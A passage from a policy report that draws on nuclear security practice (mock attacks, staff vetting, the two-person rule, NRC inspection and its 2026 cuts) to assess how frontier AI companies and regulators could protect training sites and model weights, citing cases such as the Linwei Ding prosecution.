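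### Testing AI sites so far

No AI company appears to have published the results of a physical mock attack on a training site. Companies may well hire people to test their buildings and keep the results private, and it would be sensible to keep the details private. No agency requires them to run these tests. The NRC said in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, that it knew of no other federal regulator that ran such exercises at private sites.

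RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights recommended that AI companies hire advanced outside teams to attack their security by realistically imitating the attackers the companies worry about, a practice called red-teaming. The advice rightly covers far more than buildings, because a team that combined attempts on the computers, the staff and the building would come much closer to a real intelligence operation than a force-on-force exercise does. The SL5 team's work on staged attacks could eventually provide a common method.

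The nuclear record suggests two additions to RAND's advice. An outside team is independent only if the people it tests can't choose it, limit it or end its contract because it won. The company should also have to keep any defenses it added for the test, as the Energy Department required of its own sites. A company could also publish how many tests it held and how many it failed, which wouldn't reveal any weakness and is roughly what the NRC has done for nuclear plants until now.

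## How could a training site limit what its own staff can do?

A training site could screen people before giving them access, keep checking them afterwards, and require two people for the most sensitive work. Nuclear sites do all three. Screening is the hardest of the three for an AI company to copy, because federal law gives nuclear licensees powers that ordinary employers lack. It can also miss insiders, since several of those described below gave no known cause for concern when they started work.

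### Getting access to a nuclear plant

The NRC's access authorization rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers anyone, including contractors, who wants to enter the protected area of a nuclear power plant without an escort. Applicants first consent to a background investigation and disclose their personal history. The licensee verifies their identity, past jobs, education and military service, reviews their credit history, and asks people who know them about their character. It also sends their fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal records check.

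Applicants next undergo a psychological assessment. They take a standardized personality test, and a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose results raise questions or whose jobs are especially sensitive. The test is better suited to detecting instability than disloyalty. Applicants must also pass drug and alcohol tests under 10 CFR part 26, the NRC's fitness-for-duty rules.

A reviewing official at the company then weighs the results. Anyone the company turns down can learn why and ask for an impartial review. Licensees share records of these refusals, so applicants can't hide one when they apply to another plant.

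Staff with unescorted access to a nuclear site still can't enter every area. The licensee keeps a separate list of who may enter each vital area, and managers must reapprove it at least every 31 days. This is one of the easiest nuclear rules for an AI company to copy, because managers only have to check regularly whether each person still needs access, without investigating anyone's private life.

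### Checks after hiring

Random drug and alcohol tests continue for as long as someone has access. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people covered. At that minimum, a person has about a 39 percent chance of being tested at least once in a year if the draws are spread evenly, because some people are picked more than once. Licensees also test people who seem impaired or have been involved in certain accidents. Anyone caught trying to cheat a test permanently loses access.

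Under the behavioral observation program, everyone with unescorted access learns to notice and report worrying changes in colleagues. Employees must report their own arrests, and supervisors review their staff every year. The licensee repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people such as guards, reactor operators and those who control important plant computers. People in these sensitive jobs also have a new psychological assessment every five years.

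Drug testing would be the least useful of these controls at a training site. An impaired reactor operator can cause an accident within minutes, while a drug problem in someone with access to model weights matters mainly because it might make them unreliable or easier to blackmail. Behavioral observation is more relevant, but it depends on people reporting their friends.

### The two-person rule

The two-person rule is meant to guard against people whom screening misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends constant surveillance of anyone in the areas that hold the most sensitive nuclear material, and suggests that co-workers can provide it by watching each other. Both people must know enough about the work to recognize an unauthorized act.

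The rule helps because a site is much less likely to have two disloyal employees than one. Suppose 100 people have access to the weights, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is about 10 percent, but the chance that at least two are is only about 0.5 percent. The real benefit is probably smaller, because someone who has recruited one employee may try to recruit another, and a disloyal employee may be able to fool a loyal partner.

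The agency's guidance on insiders makes the rule part of a wider scheme. Insiders are dangerous because they combine access, authority and knowledge, so a site should first limit how many people have all three. It should then have ways to detect, delay and stop an insider who still attempts a malicious act. This advice is useful to an AI company, where one senior engineer might be able to read the weights, change who else can read them, and switch off the logs.

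### The Energy Department's stricter program

The US Department of Energy runs a Human Reliability Program for people who handle nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-usable material. They need a top-level government clearance before they start. Each year they must pass a supervisor's review, a security review, at least one random drug test and a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation. They also undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test.

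The yearly cycle is the main difference from a power plant, where five years can pass between criminal checks. The department can also withdraw certification temporarily, and a worried supervisor can take someone off sensitive work at once, without proof of misconduct. An AI company could do the same if it kept the person's pay and status intact, because managers would then hesitate less to act on a modest concern.

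The two US fuel factories that guard against theft, the nuclear sites most like a store of model weights, also rely on the government and not just the company to vet staff. Their staff need federal authorization, based on a government investigation, to work with weapons-usable material.

### The NRC's 2026 proposals

The rule the NRC proposed in June would loosen several of these controls at power plants. For most of a licensee's own employees, the random testing rate would fall from 50 to 25 percent, which would lower each employee's chance of being tested in a given year from about 39 to about 22 percent. Guards, reactor operators and some supervisors would stay at 50 percent. The NRC bases the change on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees.

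Licensees could also make drug tests harder to cheat by using saliva for every kind of test, since staff can watch a person give a saliva sample. Between 25 and 30 percent of drug testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, mostly by people who hand in urine that isn't their own.

The proposed changes to access authorization are mostly reductions:

- Licensees would check credit history only before first granting access.
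- Supervisors who see an employee often enough to judge their reliability would no longer write a yearly review.
- Plants that joined a government monitoring service, such as the FBI's Rap Back, could repeat criminal checks less often.
- Licensees would audit their own programs every three years instead of every two, and their contractors' programs every two years instead of every year.

Rap Back sends an alert when someone already in the system has a new recorded arrest, so it could be better than a check every few years. The case for dropping repeat credit checks is weaker. The NRC says experience has shown they add little, but it gives no figures, and debt is one of the few signs a company can see from outside that an employee is under pressure.

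A nuclear plant could skip psychological assessments and most training in behavioral observation if it had no achievable target sets, even without intervention by guards or operators. That makes sense if no employee could cause a serious radioactive release. The exemption would be a bad model for protecting AI weights, because no building design makes a stolen copy harmless.

### What nuclear insiders did

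In August 2014, somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine at Doel 4, a reactor in Belgium. The turbine was badly damaged. The reactor shut down safely but stayed offline for more than four months, and estimates of the cost exceeded €100 million. Investigators treated it as sabotage by someone with access to the plant, but no one is publicly known to have been convicted. The operator later added cameras and stopped people from entering some areas alone.

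The site's vetting and access controls narrowed the list of suspects but did not prevent the damage or reveal the culprit. The turbine was also outside the nuclear part of the plant. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it applied its strictest staff rules only to the rooms that hold the weights and let people it had barely checked work on the cooling equipment.

The Doel investigation drew attention to a contractor who had passed a security check, worked in sensitive parts of the plant, and left Belgium in 2012 to fight in Syria. Nobody has shown that he was involved with the turbine. His case shows why a check made at hiring becomes less useful over time.

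Employees sometimes know about a colleague's plans when the company doesn't. In 2012, police arrested a senior operator from the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois over an armed carjacking. The NRC later found that a co-worker had known about his criminal plans and hadn't reported them, even though the plant had a behavioral observation program.

The best-known theft of nuclear material by an insider was also slow. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving employee at a Russian research institute near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The institute didn't notice, and police found the material by chance when they arrested him with some neighbors who were suspected of an unrelated theft.

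### Linwei Ding at Google

The most important prosecution for stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He began copying files in 2022, when a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the pages described Google's AI chips, the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a specialized network card. The trade secrets in the case resembled instructions for building a training site, and none was a set of model weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer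 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google discovered most of this late. According to the 2024 indictment, a company investigator questioned Ding in early December 2023 about some newer uploads. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer and resigned.

Google then learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company, and searched his past network activity. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work (Tucker 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

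A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

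On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He was appealing his conviction at the time (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

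If the judge's description is right, the case is worrying for AI companies. A disorganized thief copied files for almost a year at a company with excellent engineers. A professional recruited by a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to catch.

More vetting in 2019 might have found nothing, since the known thefts began three years later. Rules on second jobs and foreign travel were more relevant, but they work only if somebody checks what staff report. Blocking uploads to outside accounts would have helped more than either. The badge trick would also have been harder if an identity check at the entrance had confirmed who was holding the badge.

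Apple had a similar case earlier, in 2018, when Xiaolang Zhang, who worked on its self-driving car project, said he was resigning and moving to China. Apple then reviewed his recent activity and found that he had taken confidential material. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and later received a 120-day sentence. Both companies looked closely only after they had a reason to be suspicious, which suggests that employers should routinely review the previous year's downloads before someone with sensitive access leaves.

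### The SL5 draft's five staff tiers

Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every position at an AI company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Each level adds to the obligations of the one below. These staff levels are separate from RAND's five security levels.

| Tier | Screening | Added obligations |
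|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Personal disclosure form and background checks | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same, in more depth | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel; agreement to dual approval |
| SenL-5, for custodians of the weights | Interviews as for SenL-4 | Special custodian rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

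The company would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, much more often than a nuclear power plant does and close to the Energy Department's yearly cycle. Monitoring would also increase with each tier, from occasional criminal checks and account audits to close tracking of how custodians use the most restricted systems.

People at SenL-5 could enter a Red Zone, one of the draft's sealed rooms, without an escort, but they could not be there alone. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and outside technicians, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company would log everything they did.

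Sensitive operations on the weights would also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The company could enforce this with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret key so that neither person could use it alone. This is stronger than a rule on paper because a single employee can't ignore it. The draft quotes NIST's advice to consider rotating the pairs so that two people have less chance to conspire.

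The draft describes SenL-5 as a tier for weight custodians, but it also requires everyone who works on the protected network to do so from a Red Zone. Ordinary researchers and the technicians who replace failed hardware would therefore need either the highest clearance or an escort all day. A company would probably end up giving SenL-5 to many more people than the few who need to handle the weights, and each addition would make a disloyal custodian more likely. A separate tier for researchers who may enter a Red Zone but can't approve operations on the weights would solve much of this problem.

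The tiers cover only people, because the draft leaves measures against misaligned AI models, its other kind of insider, to later versions.

These controls protect model weights better than they protect research methods. As RAND points out in its study of algorithmic insights, methods can also leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Requiring two people to approve copying a file does not prevent either kind of leak.

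### How deeply may a private company investigate?

Thiergart and colleagues list the limits of private vetting first among the draft's open questions. Staff in all five tiers would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form for US security clearance applicants. The company could check the answers only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. They leave open whether this vetting would be enough for SL5.

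A company's own background check is probably not enough against a leading foreign state. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service is likely to have a clean criminal record, a good credit score and references who believe what they say. Evidence of that connection is more likely to be in government files. According to a RAND guide for applicants, US vetting is meant to establish whether people can be trusted, both when they are hired and throughout their service, and an agency has more information for that than a company does.

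Several US laws also limit what a private employer can do:

- **Criminal records:** Federal law requires nuclear licensees to fingerprint applicants for unescorted access and send the prints to the FBI. Most private employers can't search the FBI's fingerprint records unless a law specifically allows it.
- **Polygraphs:** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.
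- **Psychological tests:** The Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids medical examinations before a job offer. For existing staff they must be related to the job and necessary for the business.
- **Drugs:** California protects most workers from losing a job over cannabis use outside work, but makes an exception for testing that federal law requires.

Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the monitoring they propose would be feasible in California and Illinois. California regulates background reports and gives employees rights over their personal data. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. California matters most because several leading AI companies are headquartered there.

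A classified government contract, one of the remedies in the draft, would only partly solve the problem. The government could investigate staff who needed classified information for that contract, but commercial model weights are not automatically classified, so a researcher who worked only on them would have no obvious reason to receive a clearance. Nevo proposes a national program to reach SL5 that would include personnel security, which could be a way to design more suitable vetting. The simplest nuclear precedent to follow would be a law that lets companies submit fingerprints for a defined group of staff, with rules on consent, accuracy and appeals.

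### Foreign-born researchers

Stricter vetting could drive away people whom AI companies need. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37 percent in the US. A rule that excluded foreign citizens would clearly damage research and might lead some of them to work for the rivals it was meant to stop.

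Excluding foreigners would often be illegal too. US immigration law generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The draft doesn't exclude foreigners, but it leaves open how to screen them to an equivalent standard.

Companies should judge staff by their conduct instead of their birthplace. In Ding's case the warning signs were secret work for other companies and unauthorized copying, which would be equally serious in someone born in California. But a process that applies the same rules to everyone could still reject more foreigners, because checks in another country may take longer or be impossible, and a foreign government may threaten an employee's relatives. The company should therefore publish its rejection rates by nationality internally and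 allow appeals.

The US has already made mistakes of this kind. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a Chinese-born professor at MIT, of hiding links to China, then dropped the case in 2022 after concluding that they could not prove it. He had spent a year under indictment. A private company could ruin a career with much less evidence, and outsiders might never hear about it.

### Privacy and slower research

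It is hard to justify requiring every employee to complete the proposed disclosure form. A marketing employee with ordinary office access would have to fill out a form modeled on one used for access to government secrets. Nuclear plants apply their full checks only to people who have access to the protected area or perform other sensitive duties, and an AI company could likewise require the form only from people who can reach the weights or the systems that protect them.

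Staff rules also differ from criminal law. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's employee rules into crimes, and told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without breaking the law. The jury still convicted him, but the distinction is important in less serious cases, such as an undeclared second job, where a company can remove someone's access without treating the person as a spy.

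Researchers also have reason to worry about delays, because waiting for a second approver or an escort could make a five-minute task take an afternoon. Running experiments outside the areas that hold the weights, as the draft allows, would limit this, and a company could keep approvers on duty around the clock. Some delays would remain, especially for work that examines the inside of a model and needs direct access to its weights. Much safety research is like this, so a company should measure the delays and not assume that they will affect only commercial work.

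### Whistleblowers

An insider program can also become a way to punish critics. According to the NIST text in the SL5 draft, disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. But an employee who keeps objecting to an unsafe decision may look disgruntled and will probably have conflicts with colleagues.

In 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said that a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, because the company holds most of the evidence and has a legitimate reason to keep some of it secret.

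Nuclear workers have better protection than AI workers. Federal law forbids their employers from punishing them for raising safety concerns, and they can take those concerns directly to the NRC. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers, but AI workers have no regulator with comparable powers over the site. Until they have one, a company could let someone outside the employee's chain of command decide whether to withdraw access, require written reasons, and offer an appeal to someone it can't dismiss for disagreeing. It should also state clearly that its confidentiality rules don't prevent staff from reporting a danger to the authorities.

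## Who could inspect a training site and enforce the rules?

No US agency has general authority to inspect the security of a frontier training site, or to close one that is badly protected. The NRC has both powers over nuclear plants. Its record shows what regular inspection can find, and how hard it is for outsiders to judge the inspector's work. For AI, RAND has outlined four possible arrangements, from a new regulator to voluntary cooperation.

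### How the NRC inspects a plant

Inspectors check a nuclear site against federal rules and its own security plan, which the NRC has approved. The plan specifies how the company will meet its general duties at that site, so an inspector can check whether the company is doing what it said it would do.

Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients, reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating reactor. They see the plant's daily routine, while specialists from the regional offices visit to examine particular subjects in more depth. In 2025 these specialists had 11 security procedures to complete, some every year and others every two or three years, covering areas such as access control, guard training, drug testing and cybersecurity.

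Power plant licensees also report one security figure, the availability of their intrusion detection systems, to the NRC every quarter. An AI company could easily collect the same figure, which would show whether the company repairs its alarms promptly.

The NRC grades each inspection finding at a power plant by color:

- Green: very low significance.
- White: low to moderate significance.
- Yellow: substantial significance.
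- Red: high significance.

After a Green finding, the licensee has to correct the problem, and the NRC normally does nothing more. Worse findings bring extra inspections and can lead the NRC to order the plant shut down. At the two Category I fuel factories, the NRC assigns violations one of four severity levels instead of a color, with level I the most serious. It also uses severity levels at power plants for violations that were deliberate, had actual consequences or obstructed its oversight.

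An AI regulator would need a range of sanctions like the NRC's, which run from notices of violation and fines to suspending or revoking a licence. A company would know that a regulator whose only sanction was closing a site would probably hesitate to do so over a broken camera.

### What inspectors found in 2025

The NRC carried out 162 security inspections in 2025 and made 64 findings, according to its report to Congress. None of the findings was above Green, and five others were violations at the lowest severity level. Two violations, both at power plants, were more serious and led to escalated enforcement. The NRC describes them only in a nonpublic annex.

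Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. Inspectors completed the cybersecurity procedure 26 times, with an average of about 1.6 findings each time. They completed the access control procedure 53 times and had three findings, and their 27 reviews of guard training had none. The three violations at the fuel factories all concerned access control.

The gap exists partly because plants have had guards and fences for decades, while the NRC issued its cybersecurity rule in 2009 and added cybersecurity to its routine inspections only in 2022. Almost everything would be new at an AI site, so a regulator should expect many findings in the first few years and not take them as proof that inspection has failed.

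Total findings fell by 48 percent from 2024, while inspections fell by only 10 percent. The NRC attributes the drop in findings to fewer problems in several areas and to its own shift toward inspecting what matters most. In June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a licensee was performing badly. The drop could therefore mean that plants became more secure or that inspectors looked at less, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

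### Why the inspector is hard to judge

The NRC tells the public whether a power plant has a security finding above Green but withholds the details, as it does for violations at the fuel factories. This is reasonable, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker, but it also means that outsiders can't check whether a problem graded Green really was minor. They have some reason to doubt such grades, because the NRC graded every failed mock attack from 2018 to 2025 Green.

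An auditor with access to the restricted material can fill part of this gap. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found the program "fundamentally robust" but often inconsistent. Inspectors identified 339 cybersecurity deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025. Some licensees told the auditors that many findings came from unclear guidance, and that inspectors judged the same controls differently. During one inspection the auditors watched, inspectors and the licensee repeatedly discussed how to evaluate particular controls.

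After every cybersecurity inspection, the NRC tries to correct for this by holding an internal meeting where staff from all four regions discuss the findings and may change them. The practice is sensible, but the auditors found that licensees didn't always know why a finding had changed.

The audit also found problems with preparation. Inspectors are supposed to ask a plant for documents at least 120 days before they arrive, but 64 percent of the 109 initial requests the auditors checked went out late. Thirteen left the licensee 20 days or less to reply, and some left as few as eight. Nine of the 11 licensees that answered a survey said inspectors first asked for unnecessary or repeated information. These ordinary management failures matter because inspectors who spend their week sorting documents have less time to look at the plant.

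The July 2012 break-in at Y-12, the Tennessee weapons plant where guards had seen the plans for a mock attack in 2003, is a much more serious case. The Energy Department owns the plant, and the NRC does not inspect it. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences and reached the outside of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on it before a guard confronted them.

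Official evaluations had given the plant's security good marks before the break-in. The Energy Department's inspector general then found a poor response to alarms and a backlog of broken security equipment. Federal officials at the site had known about the backlog, but some believed they could not intervene because department policy was to rely on contractors' own assurance systems. Oversight failed mainly because officials did not act on what they knew. An inspector at an AI training site would need the authority to demand repairs, and would have to test equipment directly instead of relying on the company's reports.

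### The 2026 cuts

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a large reduction in security inspection, alongside their decision on mock attacks. Two new procedures replace eight of the 11 old ones. Inspectors will use the procedure for checking nuclear material records only when needed, not routinely. The routine program will then have four procedures, the two new ones and those for cybersecurity and mock attacks.

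Resident inspectors carry out the first new procedure, which covers daily security operations. It requires at least 16 hours a year at each plant, and the NRC's *Security Operations* (2026) budgets up to 24. Regional specialists carry out the second, which takes at least 64 hours a year. They choose samples from eight areas, including access control, equipment testing, staff screening and target sets, and can concentrate on whatever seems weakest at each plant.

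King's staff paper reports a fall from 287 inspection hours a year to between 149 and 170, but this compares the old program's normal hours with the new program's minimum. The minimum hours King lists for the old procedures total only about 99 a year, if each is spread over its inspection cycle, so the new minimum is higher than the old one. Whether inspection is cut in half will depend on how often inspectors do more than the minimum.

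The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the cut in inspection hours partly by arguing that inspectors should look at how well a plant's security works as a whole and spend less time checking individual rules. I find the case for this shift persuasive, since inspectors learn more from watching guards respond to an alarm than from reading their training records. But the NRC could have made the shift without cutting hours.

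In March, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, made the broader argument to reporters that nuclear plants were among the best-protected industrial sites in the country and probably not the most attractive targets (Camacho (2026), in *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). He may well be right, but the plants became so well protected under the stricter inspections, so their current security is weak evidence of how secure they will be under lighter ones.

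Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that the NRC is giving security work to resident inspectors who are already overwhelmed and have no specialized security training. The NRC staff said the residents would need only limited training, but the disadvantages they listed included a weaker ability to notice violations in lower-risk areas and longer gaps between inspections of some subjects. The industry complained that so much flexibility would make it harder to prepare for inspections, which is an advantage from a security point of view.

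The cybersecurity decision is the hardest to defend. Inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, reducing the yearly number from 27 to 19, and each team will have one outside expert instead of two. King's paper argues that many findings were to be expected under a new requirement and that plants now comply better. The inspector general's audit also showed that findings had fallen, but new issues kept emerging at each site. A three-year gap would make even less sense for AI, because a company could replace most of its chips and train several generations of models between visits.

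Other changes will make a decline harder to see. The NRC will record fewer findings of very low significance. White findings that licensees report themselves will no longer count toward stricter oversight, which gives licensees a reason to report problems but makes a plant's official standing less informative. According to Morgan Lewis, NRC staff can now make most future changes to the oversight program without a vote by the commissioners, and may announce them in notes that are not always public.

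The commissioners' instruction in Safford to adjust oversight promptly after a significant decline will work only if the remaining inspections can detect such a decline. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked the NRC what level of performance would make it restore a requirement it had removed. They also asked whether it had assessed the combined effect of all its reforms on safety, security and independent oversight.

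At the same time, the NRC says it is reorganizing, moving its security office's policy work into the office that regulates reactors and its inspection work into a new office under a chief reactor inspector. Lyman says this eliminates an office created after the September 11 attacks to give security more weight. A single inspection office could make judgments more consistent, but security will no longer have a senior official whose main job is to argue for it. Commissioner Crowell (2026) told a Senate committee in May that he worried about whether the staff had enough people and resources to handle the coming workload without giving less attention to safety and security.

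### Britain and the international agency

Britain relies more on outcomes. Since 2017 the Office for Nuclear Regulation has assessed security plans against principles that describe what good security should achieve. The operator proposes its own measures and has to show, with evidence, that they are enough. Once the regulator approves the plan, the operator must follow it.

The regulator can enforce the approved plan in court. In October 2024, a court fined Sellafield, the company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for cybersecurity failings over four years. The charges included failing to follow its approved security plan. The regulator prosecuted even though it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

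Judging security by its results suits AI because nobody yet knows the best way to protect a training site, and a detailed rule would soon be out of date. But it needs very capable inspectors, who must decide whether an unfamiliar design would stop a foreign intelligence service. That is harder than checking the height of a fence, and a new agency might not have the expertise. A regulator could start with a few fixed requirements, such as working alarms and current access lists, and judge the rest by results.

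The International Atomic Energy Agency advises countries on nuclear security but does not enforce its advice. Since the 1990s, it has sent teams of foreign experts to review a country's nuclear security at that country's request. The teams compare national rules with international guidance, often visit a site, and give the government a confidential report. The US received one of these teams in 2013. Governments can ignore the recommendations, and some never invite a team.

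The IAEA's better-known inspectors check, under binding agreements, that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. They do not test the guards. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have these inspections in mind. Such inspections could help to verify an agreement between governments about AI training, but they would not by themselves make any site harder to steal from. Confidential advisory visits would be much easier to arrange among friendly countries, and companies might accept them because the visitors could not punish them.

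### Who can inspect an AI site today?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests frontier models for the US government, has no power to inspect a site's security. It works with companies through voluntary agreements, and a company could legally refuse a visit. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation.

CISA can advise a data center's owner but can't compel the owner to act. It had stronger powers over chemical plants until July 2023, when Congress let the legal authority for their inspection program expire. The Department of Homeland Security started the program in 2007 to inspect plants that terrorists might want to rob or sabotage, and CISA later took it over. An inspection system based on a temporary law can therefore end even if nobody has shown that the danger has passed.

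Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the duty to protect the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to fix problems, and the European Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these rules give the office no express right to enter a data center, and many of the most important sites are in the US, so it would mostly have to judge a site's security from documents.

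US states have less power over security than the EU. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to report certain serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Neither law sets up regular inspections of training sites, but both could still be useful because the state could prosecute a company that publishes a false description of its security.

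The strongest existing inspection powers come with federal contracts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews security at private facilities that hold classified information, including any run by AI companies, and a facility that does badly can lose its clearance. The agency has no authority over a building that holds only commercial model weights, even if they are the company's most valuable asset.

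### RAND's four options

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to fill this gap by comparing security rules in other American industries and interviewing 17 people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field. They count seven sets of rules, although their table lists eight, including those for nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards.

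They concluded that a working system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps become more frequent. The NRC has all four, but it is now reducing verification.

Nuclear power is one of the industries where the government stepped in to prevent a catastrophe, because the public could lose far more than the company. Mitch and colleagues see a similar problem in AI, where companies are racing each other and may regard security as a delay. But they point out that AI has little history showing how one company's security failure could seriously harm society, so policymakers have to act on their own view of the risk. Those who expect a catastrophe will want something closer to the nuclear system.

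Their four options differ mainly in how much a company can refuse.

| Option | Legal basis | Inspection | Penalties | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | New law from Congress, with a new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, site inspections and government attempts to break into computer systems | Graduated penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations | High |
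| Authorization for federal use | Federal purchasing rules | Periodic audits by an outside assessor, plus regular computer scans | Suspension or loss of authorization | Medium |
| Industry certification | Agreement among companies | Periodic audits by an outside assessor, plus regular computer scans | Public disclosure, suspension or loss of the certificate | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | None needed | None required | None | Low |

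The first option most resembles the NRC. A developer would register its model, submit a security plan for approval, and accept inspections and continuing audits. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and think it is the most likely to enforce protection against foreign states. They also warn that strict rules could slow American companies, favor the richest ones, and help competitors in countries such as China.

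The second option is the most achievable, because Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI contractors. But a company could avoid it by not selling to the government. According to the paper, very strict requirements could also drive companies away, so the government would be under pressure to keep them modest.

An industry body could start sooner and would understand the technology well. The payment card industry wrote its own rules after widespread fraud, and card companies had a direct interest in making every shop follow them. AI companies don't depend on each other in that way. If one loses its weights to a foreign government, its competitors may suffer later, but they don't lose money immediately. I therefore expect certification to work against ordinary crime but fall short against states.

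These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which existing system protects best, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. The NRC's secrecy makes it hard to judge and hard to learn from. A new AI regulator could avoid some of this by publishing totals from the start, such as the number of inspections and serious findings, and the average time a company took to fix them.

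### Audits of data centers

Some proposals for inspecting data centers have another purpose: to find out what the chips are doing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a way for governments to be sure that nobody is secretly training a frontier model. Companies would first report their large data centers and training runs. Auditors of the largest sites would then receive continuing, anonymized reports on how much the chips were being used.

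An auditor could check the usage reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, a method Belfield takes from earlier work. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Inspectors could later visit to make sure that nobody had tampered with the chips or moved them, and compare what they saw with the reports.

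None of this would show whether the guards are any good. A company could report every training run honestly and still protect its weights badly. Belfield proposes separate and gradually stricter rules on physical security, cybersecurity and staff. One visit could check both training runs and security, which would save money, though the two jobs need different experts.

Belfield's method of enforcement may be more useful here than the audits themselves. Governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training needs, much as a nuclear license works. The US has tried a limited version abroad. A 2024 Commerce Department rule offered approved foreign data centers easier access to American chips, on conditions that included security measures and on-site reviews by US officials. Applying the idea to American companies at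 home would almost certainly require a new law. Belfield acknowledges that the method would also be less effective if companies learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips or with chips spread over many small sites.

Inspecting AI sites would not take many people. If there were ten frontier training sites and each received the 287 hours of inspection a year that the NRC once planned for a power plant, the total would be 2,870 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Even if preparation, travel and follow-up multiplied that several times, a small office could handle it. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder. The NRC has only 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors for 55 plants, and eight of them have less than a year's experience. An AI regulator would compete for similar people with the companies it inspects, which can pay far more.

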